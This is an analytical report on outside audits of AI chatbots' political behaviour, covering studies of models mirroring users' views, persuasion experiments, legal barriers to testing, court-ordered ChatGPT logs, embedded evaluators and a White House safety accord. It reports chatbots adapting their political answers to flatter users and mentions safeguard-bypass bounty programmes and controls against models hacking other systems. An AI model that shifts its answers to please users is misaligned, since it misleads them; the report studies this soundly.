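Timoneda ran 7,500 longer conversations with six systems in 2026. In each one, a scripted user spent seven turns revealing a view on a topic, asked for the system's opinion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers, and counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without taking a position. For abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases):

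| System | Share of answers that took no position | Range of average positions across types of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Near the middle |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

The results for GPT-5.5 show how the two kinds of finding are compatible. Its answers averaged 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing and 8.40 for strong liberals. The answers to strong liberals were more liberal than the default, but probably still milder than the views of a strong liberal, who might be near 10. For strong conservatives the average was 4.82, almost exactly neutral, so mimicry brought the answers closer to the centre. That average combines liberal, neutral and conservative answers.

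Claude's mimicry was weaker, but it took a position far more often with strong conservatives (35 percent of answers) than with everyone else (about 3 percent). An auditor who scored refusals as neutral would have missed this difference.

On climate change, four systems gave believers and sceptics almost identical answers. Gemma often declined to answer sceptics. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok's average fell from 9.64 for strangers to 6.78 for strong sceptics. All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. All six also adapted to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, which Timoneda included as a harmless control. They can evidently adapt, so their restraint on politics probably reflects how their developers trained or configured them.

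Timoneda had also saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026. With refusals scored as 5, the average score on abortion fell only slightly, from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3. But when Grok 3 took a position with strong liberals, it averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 depending on the turn. Auditors can no longer query Grok 3, so nobody outside xAI could have found this change without the saved transcripts.

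### Other reasons the audits disagree

The baseline explains much of the conflict, but the audits also differ in conversation length. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked one question at a time, while in Timoneda's conversations the mimicry grew over several turns. After the user's first statement about abortion, DeepSeek's replies moved 0.35 points toward the user for each step on a five-step scale of political identity. By the fourth statement, they moved 1.08 points per step. When the user then asked for its opinion, DeepSeek usually declined to give one. An auditor who scored only that last answer would have called DeepSeek reticent and missed the sympathetic replies that came before it.

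The audits also differ in how they disclose the user's politics to the chatbot. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues stated the user's ideology outright. Timoneda's users gave opinions only on abortion, and all the systems roughly inferred their overall politics. When the users then asked about gun control, only Grok's answers followed their views on abortion. Bisbee and colleagues found wider effects, with both ChatGPT and Grok matching their book recommendations to the user's politics. Neither Timoneda nor Bisbee and colleagues tested whether a conversation about abortion can affect an answer about guns months later, which matters a great deal for an assistant with memory.

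The method of access also affects what an audit can show. Timoneda reached the closed models through their developers' APIs and ran the open-weight ones on local machines. This is cheap and repeatable, but it can miss the instructions, filters and memory that a consumer app may add. For Google, Timoneda tested Gemma, an open-weight model, so the result may not apply to the Gemini app. Xia and colleagues tested the features that people use, but they could not tell whether the model, its instructions or a filter had toned down the text.

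### Do people's attitudes change?

A chatbot's tendency to agree with its users is different from its ability to change their minds. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned American voters to discuss political issues with a chatbot that was meant to inform them and had no instruction to persuade. These voters became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. Separately, the researchers compared 31 models with voters, judges and legislators, and found that models that were moderate on average were often strongly liberal on some issues and strongly conservative on others. The direction of any influence on users may therefore depend on the issue.

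*DeliberationBench* (2026) compared the effects of chatbot conversations and deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public discusses an issue. The two tended to shift opinions in similar ways. But the deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, and the study found no evidence that the chatbot conversations did. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance.

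Researchers asked for these conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) came closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, participants used a chatbot that researchers had secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. It shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a third of the 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found after about seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed, although the two studies measured different attitudes.

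The effect may be small partly because many people avoid political content when they have the choice. People on X see political posts without asking for them, whereas a chatbot mostly discusses what the user brings up. The researchers warn that a company could have more influence if its chatbot raised politics more often or argued more forcefully.

This is reassuring about one kind of covert campaign, but it doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary chatbot, which might agree with users instead of opposing them. None of these experiments compared people who used an unmodified commercial chatbot for weeks with people who didn't.

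### What Anthropic and OpenAI test

OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests that measure political lean in answers to single prompts. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts with five different political slants and grades the answers for bias, as Timoneda describes. Anthropic asks its models to argue for opposing positions in paired prompts, and scores how even-handedly they respond and how often they refuse. *LLM Civic Discourse* notes that Anthropic aims for even-handedness and OpenAI primarily for objectivity. These goals can conflict when the evidence favours one side.

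Both tests vary the prompt but leave out the user's history. A model could do well on Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for and against gun control, yet still tell conservatives and liberals different things when they ask for its opinion. According to Timoneda, neither company's published guidance explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Timoneda suggests that developers publish four results for each topic with every release: how many users get an answer, whether getting one depends on their politics, whether the position the model takes depends on their politics, and what a refusal conveys.

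A developer that wanted less mimicry would have to give up some personalisation. Cen, a researcher Fortune (2025) interviewed about an MIT study of 16 million election answers, suggests that models start with a fairly generic answer and let the back-and-forth with the user shape the rest.

### Simulated users and real ones

Burn-Murdoch, Bisbee and colleagues, Timoneda, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues all used scripts, invented biographies or language models in place of people. Like scripted accounts on social media, these methods can show that a chatbot reacts to a user's opinions, but not how many real users reveal their politics so clearly or argue about elections for ten turns.

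Bisbee and colleagues looked for pandering in 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat. They counted partisan terms on each side, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored the user and the chatbot from −1 (liberal wording) to 1 (conservative wording). After they excluded requests for partisan texts, each one-point rise in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point rise in the chatbot's. However, a chatbot can repeat a user's term while contradicting the user, for example by saying there is little evidence of "voter fraud". The conversations were also with older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Among several hundred thousand conversations, the researchers found only three users who explicitly called themselves conservative and 39 who called themselves liberal.

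Without better usage data, nobody can turn the audit results into an estimate of the effect on the public. Suppose mimicry shifts an answer by 1 point in a long argument and by 0.1 in a single question. The average shift is 0.55 if half of all political conversations are long arguments, but about 0.12 if only 2 percent are. The developers' logs could show what share of political conversations are long arguments and how often people ask about politics. *LLM Civic Discourse* calls for large studies of how people use chatbots, so that auditors can base their test prompts on them.

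Researchers could not tell from logs alone whether chatbot memory makes people's politics more extreme. They would also need to survey users who have memory and a holdout group without it. To compare a chatbot with web search, they would need to know what similar people read when they search instead, which is mostly outside the developer's logs.

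## Barriers to testing from outside: contracts, computer-misuse law and private conversations

An outsider who wants to test a chatbot as people use it needs either test accounts or real users' conversations. Running test accounts with a script usually breaks the company's terms of service, and for years American researchers had reason to fear that it was also a crime. Real conversations are harder to get because they are private.

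### When breaking the terms is a crime

The main US law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It covers people who access a computer "without authorization" and people who obtain information by going beyond the permission they have. Prosecutors have sometimes argued that a website's terms of service set the limits of that permission. On that view, a researcher who invented a profile on a site that required real names could go to prison.

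In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), academics who audit algorithms challenged that view. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by posting fake jobseekers and fake vacancies, and asked a federal court in Washington to rule in advance that the First Amendment protected them from prosecution. Judge John Bates decided that breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the Act. Otherwise, he wrote, each website would become "its own criminal jurisdiction". He then dismissed the case as moot without ruling on whether the constitution protects audits. Other judges don't have to follow his decision, because it came from a trial court.

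The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but department rules forbade using it for private purposes. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. By six votes to three, the court held that Van Buren had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to obtain the information, whatever his reason for wanting it.

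In a footnote in Van Buren, the court left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract can too. A researcher who signs up for a chatbot and asks it about abortion faces little legal risk. The risk is greater for someone who opens new accounts after the company has banned the old ones and sent a letter telling them to stop. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), an appeals court held that a company broke the Act by continuing to collect data through users' accounts after receiving such a letter, even though the users had agreed to it. It is unclear how much of that ruling still holds after Van Buren.

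In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely for breaking terms of service, and gave fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites as an example. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing under the Act, and a later administration could withdraw it.

### Lawsuits, bans and closures

Companies can also sue for breach of contract, and the criminal cases did not change that. In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ Labs, a firm that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

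An auditor's legal risk depends heavily on whether they log in. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), a judge found that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Haroon and colleagues' logged-out YouTube browsers would therefore be easier to defend than the trained accounts in the TikTok audits. Auditors studying a chatbot's memory can't rely on this ruling, because they need an account to build up a history and must accept the company's terms to open one.

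X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate shows the limits of contract claims. The nonprofit had scraped posts for research that criticised X for leaving up what the group considered disinformation. X sued in July 2023. Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* reports that X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He would not let X use a contract claim to recover compensation for advertising it lost because of the group's publications without proving defamation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a brief supporting the nonprofit that made much the same argument. X appealed.

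The ruling protects criticism more than it protects scraping. A platform that could show real harm from the scraping itself, such as overloaded servers, would have a better claim. A lawsuit can also do damage even if the company doesn't win. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, reported in 2023 that X had placed big companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X responded that the group had engineered the result by using an account that followed only extremists and major brands, and by repeatedly refreshing its feed. That would be a fair criticism of a sock-puppet audit, but X made it in court, whereas researchers normally do so in journals. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed with International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an appeals court overturned an order that had stopped X from pursuing the group in Ireland and Singapore, because Media Matters had waited too long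 to ask for the order. The group says it has spent millions of dollars, which few university researchers could afford.

A company can usually stop outside testing without going to court. Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, in which thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its official research tools. Facebook said it was protecting privacy under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC publicly corrected this, writing that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research, but Facebook did not restore the accounts. The volunteers' consent protected the researchers against complaints from the volunteers, but it did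 not prevent Facebook from shutting the researchers out.

Companies can also withdraw a service when no researcher has broken any rule. In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was open to academics and nonprofits that applied, but not to most commercial newsrooms.

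### What AI companies' terms allow

AI companies revise their terms often. As they stood in 2025, the main provisions that affect auditors were these:

| Company | Automated use and accounts | Getting round safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No automatic extraction of data or answers from ChatGPT; accurate registration details | Forbidden |
| Anthropic | No bots or scripts in the consumer apps without permission; developers may use the API | Forbidden without authorisation |
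| Google | No automated access that ignores a page's machine-readable instructions; no fake accounts | Forbidden except in Google's own testing programmes |
| xAI | No scraping of X, where many people use Grok, without written consent | Forbidden except for official testers and people who follow its disclosure process |

The restrictions on bypassing safeguards matter a lot to people who test whether a chatbot will help build a weapon. They matter less for political audits, because auditors don't need to bypass safeguards to get a chatbot to discuss gun control.

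The restrictions on automation and accounts are the bigger problem. Sending questions through an API, as Timoneda did, is ordinary paid use, but it generally leaves out the user's history. To test whether months of remembered conversations change a chatbot's answers, an auditor would want a script to run many consumer accounts with different invented politics, and the terms restrict both the script and the accounts. Typing everything by hand would avoid the problem with scripts but not the one with invented identities, and at a minute a turn, Timoneda's 7,500 ten-turn conversations would take 1,250 hours.

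So the terms allow the easy audits but obstruct the ones that would reveal the most about real use. The companies have reasons for these restrictions that are unrelated to auditors, since spammers run fake accounts and a competitor can train its own model on answers it has collected in bulk.

### A safe harbour for research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researchers follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close researchers' accounts for doing that research. Both are necessary, because researchers protected from lawsuits still can't test a product if the company closes their accounts.

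Their most important condition is that companies should not be the only judges of good faith, a role that Meta's and Anthropic's policies gave them at the time. If an auditor published an embarrassing finding about a chatbot's politics, the company could decide that the research was in bad faith, and the promise would not protect the auditor when it was needed.

Since then, companies have mostly adopted narrower arrangements. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran bounty programmes that paid selected testers to get past their models' safeguards, mainly those against helping with biological and chemical weapons. Such programmes let testers do things that would otherwise break the company's terms, but the company chooses the task, so the permission would not cover an unrequested audit of political answers.

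The main objection to a broader safe harbour is that it would shield misuse. Someone caught extracting instructions for a pathogen could claim to be doing research, and the company might hesitate to close the account while it checked. A political audit does not pose this danger, but an auditor who runs hundreds of accounts, pretending to be conservatives and liberals and arguing about elections, can look much like someone preparing a propaganda operation.

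Researchers could register with a university or independent body before they start. That body could confirm who they are, and the company could exempt their test accounts from its automatic bans while still acting against anything dangerous. But if the company knows which accounts belong to auditors, it could treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. The independent body could instead keep the list of accounts and reveal an account's status only when the company is about to ban it. That would protect most of the audit, and misusers would gain little because they wouldn't be on the list.

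A safe harbour for political audits could also be much narrower than one for all safety research. It could permit a stated number of automated questions and invented identities without permitting anyone to bypass a safeguard. This would avoid most of the objection about dangerous misuse. Auditors would still not see real conversations, because permission to use test accounts does not include access to a company's logs.

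### Private conversations and the law

Anyone with the address of a YouTube video can usually watch it, so research teams can check each other's scores. A chatbot conversation has no public address. Normally only the user and the company have a copy, and the user may have deleted theirs. Asking the same question again may produce a different answer, and the company may have retired the model.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified by reasonably likely means. Replacing a user's name with a code doesn't take the data outside the GDPR if someone can still link the code to the user. The rules are stricter for some information, including health, religion and political opinions, so the conversations that matter most for a political audit are among the most protected. Exceptions for scientific research with suitable safeguards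 allow a company to share data but don't require it to, though some EU researchers have a separate statutory route to platform data. In EDPS v. SRB (2025), the EU's highest court held that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. That could help auditors who receive logs without account details, unless the text itself identifies the user.

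The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Stored Communications Act limits when some online services can disclose the content of users' communications and has no exception for research, but it is unclear whether it covers chatbot conversations. California's privacy law exempts properly de-identified data, but the company must bind recipients not to identify anyone. A company that shares conversations after promising to keep them private also risks legal action by the FTC or its users. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of misleading users by letting outside companies review their conversations without consent. The court may well reject the claim, but an auditor would also be an outside party, and the company's lawyers probably see a risk of similar claims.

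### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification software typically looks for names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that its process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code. OpenAI had an interest in stressing the risks because it was trying to avoid handing over conversations, but it is right about this risk.

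Details that are harmless separately can also identify someone in combination. If a user mentions teaching physics in a small town, having twins and suing the school board, many of the neighbours would know who it was without seeing a name. The filing cites a 2006 case in which AOL released search queries from 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

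Privacy is harder to protect in audits of memory. To see whether a chatbot comes to mimic a user over months, a researcher has to link that user's conversations. Each conversation adds details, so the linked history is the kind of data most likely to identify the user. Unlinked conversations would protect privacy better, but an auditor could use them only to study mimicry within a single conversation.

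### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

One group of outsiders obtained ChatGPT logs on a large scale by suing. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The publishers wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

In May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or privacy laws might require it (Wang, 2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September, but for several months it had kept logs that users had asked it to delete.

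The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for the 20 million that OpenAI had offered. The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over all 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search the sample for matching text and give the publishers only the relevant conversations, which the publishers' own expert estimated at 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the total. For the rest, it proposed using classifiers, software that labels a conversation by subject or purpose without anyone reading it. It also complained that the court had let the Times keep its staff's chats with OpenAI's models private.

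Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. She reasoned that even those without copied text were relevant, because OpenAI's defence rested partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the orders on 5 January 2026 and found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

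OpenAI had by then delivered the sample, but it had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, according to a filing by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). At a hearing, Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. They date from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting billions of conversations and for claiming, falsely in their view, that it could not search its logs. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practice in a hard-fought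 case, as Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports. The court has not yet decided the main copyright questions either. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling.

### What the case shows about feasibility

An OpenAI employee estimated in a sworn declaration that removing names from 20 million conversations would take only three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. The publishers think even his cost estimates were too high. The legal process took far longer. The publishers asked for logs in May 2024 and got a usable set 20 months later. By their count, the wider dispute over logs and training data had involved at least 14 motions and 11 hearings by July 2026.

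Both sides then analysed the same conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or 0.00012 percent, and that the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 percent for their own clients' works. The publishers dispute what those figures prove, saying that OpenAI's deletions distorted the sample. Still, their experts could run their own searches on the logs, whereas the academics who worked with Meta in 2020 could only watch its staff analyse the raw data.

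How the parties chose the sample also affects what it can show. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had picked, partly because it had deleted the originals, and that this left too few in which ChatGPT had searched the web. If so, the sample would also be a poor guide to political use, since questions about current events often trigger a search. Microsoft produced 8.2 million Copilot conversations in the same litigation, and says they were selected because they mentioned the publishers' websites (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*). Such a sample is useful for finding copied articles, but it can't show what share of all conversations is about politics.

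A political audit could manage with far fewer conversations. Word-for-word copying is so rare that 20 million logs yielded two dozen cases, whereas political questions are probably common. The number of randomly chosen conversations an auditor needs to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95 percent confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If 2 percent of conversations are political, an auditor would need a sample of about 75,000 conversations to estimate that share to within 0.1 percentage points. About 1,500 of them would be political, few enough for people to read. Studying small groups of users would require a larger sample.

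Heavy redaction would hurt a political audit at least as much as it hurt the publishers. A tool that strips every name can't easily distinguish a user's relatives from politicians, and an auditor can't score a political answer with all the names removed. The auditor would need a list of public figures, parties and places that the tool should leave in.

The order gives researchers no access. The publishers got the logs because the logs were relevant to their legal claim, and court rules restrict who can see them. A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT affects people's politics has no equivalent claim, and would also face OpenAI's trade-secret objections. OpenAI also points out that in an earlier music copyright case, where the court ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records, Anthropic had volunteered the sample.

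### Other ways to study real conversations

Public datasets are the easiest to use. Anyone can download WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and its users agreed to the collection. Researchers can check each other's work on it, as they can with public videos. However, people who know that strangers will read their messages may avoid the subjects an auditor cares about. Most users also had no long-term history with the chatbot. Once a dataset is public, nobody can withdraw a conversation that turns out to identify someone.

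Donated histories, like those in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, solve some of these problems. That study relied on EU law, but ChatGPT also has an export button for users elsewhere. A donor's conversations stay linked over time, and researchers can survey the donor about their politics. They can also let donors remove conversations before handing over the file, though people who delete their angriest political arguments will look more moderate than they are. Donors cannot consent for the friends and relatives they discussed. The file may also be incomplete, as TikTok's records of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts were, so auditors should compare a test account's exported file with what the account did.

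A secure research room keeps the data with its owner and lets approved researchers analyse it there, taking out only results that someone has checked for private details. Statistical agencies have long run such rooms. Judging by the copyright case, a university or public agency would be a better host than the company being audited. OpenAI had the publishers inspect its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had asked for, and that its engineers later erased their programs and search results from one machine. These are one side's allegations, from people OpenAI had reason not to help, but an auditor with unwelcome questions could be in a similar position.

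The most private option is for the developer to publish aggregate statistics. For its study *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI removed identifying details from a million messages and used software to classify them, without any member of the research team reading them. A company could use the same method to report what share of conversations are political, and even how far its model's answers shift with the user's apparent politics.

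Outsiders would then depend on the company's classifier, and small error rates can matter a lot when the subject is uncommon. Suppose 2 percent of conversations are political, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. It would flag 4.7 percent of all conversations, more than twice the true share, and only 38 percent of those would be about politics. A developer could publish the 4.7 percent figure in good faith. To correct it, someone independent would have to read a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations, which requires access to some private data, though far less than 20 million logs.

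## Access granted by AI developers

An AI developer can remove most of these barriers by inviting outsiders in. Anthropic and OpenAI offered to do so in September 2026, and later that month six companies promised the White House to bring in outside auditors. But the companies still choose the outsiders and can often cut parts of what they write. The invitations also concern dangerous capabilities and security rather than users' politics.

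### The offers to host evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to its staff, systems and documents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the arrangement on 12 September in an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would check that companies had slowed down. At Anthropic, they would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

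Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said he would welcome evaluators with the same access as an employee, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports. Anthropic soon named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training. Anthropic is paying Faculty, and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way.

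This could be much deeper access than most recommender researchers ever had. Someone with an employee's access could find out whether a company keeps a holdout group for its memory feature, or whether it changed the model halfway through a study. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor gets no more done with a million documents than with none.

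Chiodo also sees a danger in working closely with staff. Evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will make friends there, and may find it harder to criticise their friends' work. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Embedded evaluation is too new for anyone to know how often this happens, but the worry is reasonable, especially when the company pays the evaluator and can choose not to renew the contract.

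### What evaluators asked for

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that assess AI companies, published an open letter setting out conditions for these arrangements. Its members include METR, a research nonprofit, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Dozens of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. As The News International describes it, the forum asked for:

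- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors
- unhampered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different perspectives and specialities

Access to the board matters because an evaluator who reports only to the team under review depends on that team to pass on bad news. The last condition would help with capture, since one group may notice what another has stopped questioning. It also affects which subjects evaluators can cover. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. By the same reasoning, a team of specialists in cybersecurity and biological weapons would be poorly qualified to judge whether an assistant's memory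 changes users' political views, which would take people who know how to run surveys and experiments.

The signatories have an interest in the outcome, since some of them would do the evaluating. But their conditions are close to what Amodei and Altman had offered in public, and the main difference is over redaction. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said the company was very supportive of embedded evaluators.

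### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. It is a two-page document, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems or getting into them in unintended ways.
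2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The external auditor's job is therefore to assess the company's controls. If a company has no control for political influence, an auditor could carry out the third layer perfectly without ever examining political influence. The list of risks in the first layer isn't exhaustive, and a company could treat a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear as an alignment problem, but it isn't required to. The reports go to a board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them.

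The accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which customers could then mistake for an endorsement of the whole product. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who can perform them, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Financial auditors have spent decades developing rules on them. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards for AI safety, so the companies under audit will have a large say in what counts as good practice.

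Nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also told reporters that the models are very complex and hard for someone to come in and examine. The external auditors will have the same difficulty. The signatories did leave room for legislation, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

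The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting.

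The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. That could be useful if the auditors get to comment on the standards, but they would then be assessing something they helped write, which is one of the conflicts Desai describes. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, even if no one had examined anything yet.

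### Who decides what gets published

Anthropic's Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to competitors.

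The two people said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Stan also summarises the explanations the companies gave Reuters. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators, since those it has worked with before decide on their own methods and findings and on what to publish. With new firms, which are still getting to know its models, it reserves the right to review and approve reports. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and it lets evaluators tell readers about large cuts.

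These explanations only partly close the gap between the public promises and the private demands. An evaluator can stay editorially independent when a secret is removed from its report, as long as it controls the rest. It loses that independence if the company has to sign off the report, because the company can delay or refuse. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, its first embedded evaluator would work under the more restrictive rule. It makes some sense for a company to check a newcomer's report for technical mistakes, but it can do that by sending comments, without holding a veto.

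OpenAI's position is better for readers, who would at least know that something was missing. But it doesn't define a large cut, and deleting one number can matter more than deleting ten pages. Reuters also saw a contract. According to Stan, it states that the companies already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. That is far more generous than anything either company described, so terms probably vary a lot between evaluators.

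The measures under discussion to prevent leaks also have drawbacks. One idea is for company employees to observe the embedded teams at work. This might stop someone from copying files, but worried engineers would speak much less frankly with the teams, and those conversations are a large part of the reason for embedding teams at the company.

Another idea is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, a normal precaution among consultants. This would make comparisons harder in a political audit. A team asking whether ChatGPT or Claude adapts more to its users' politics would have to study one after the other, and both products might change in the meantime. The rule would also require more evaluators in a small profession, since the six signatories of the accord would need at least six separate teams if they all adopted it for their auditors.

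### Two reviews in practice

METR has worked under terms like these at both companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Three METR researchers had six days to investigate and worked from seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI redacted parts of what they wrote.

Three people working for six days can do at most 18 person-days of work. Mosnar and colleagues needed about nine person-months to repeat earlier TikTok audits from the outside. Inside access saves a lot of time because nobody has to build scrapers or guess what the company recorded, and 18 days may be enough to establish the facts of one incident. It would not be enough to find out how a chatbot affects its users' politics, because users need weeks of exposure before any effect can be measured.

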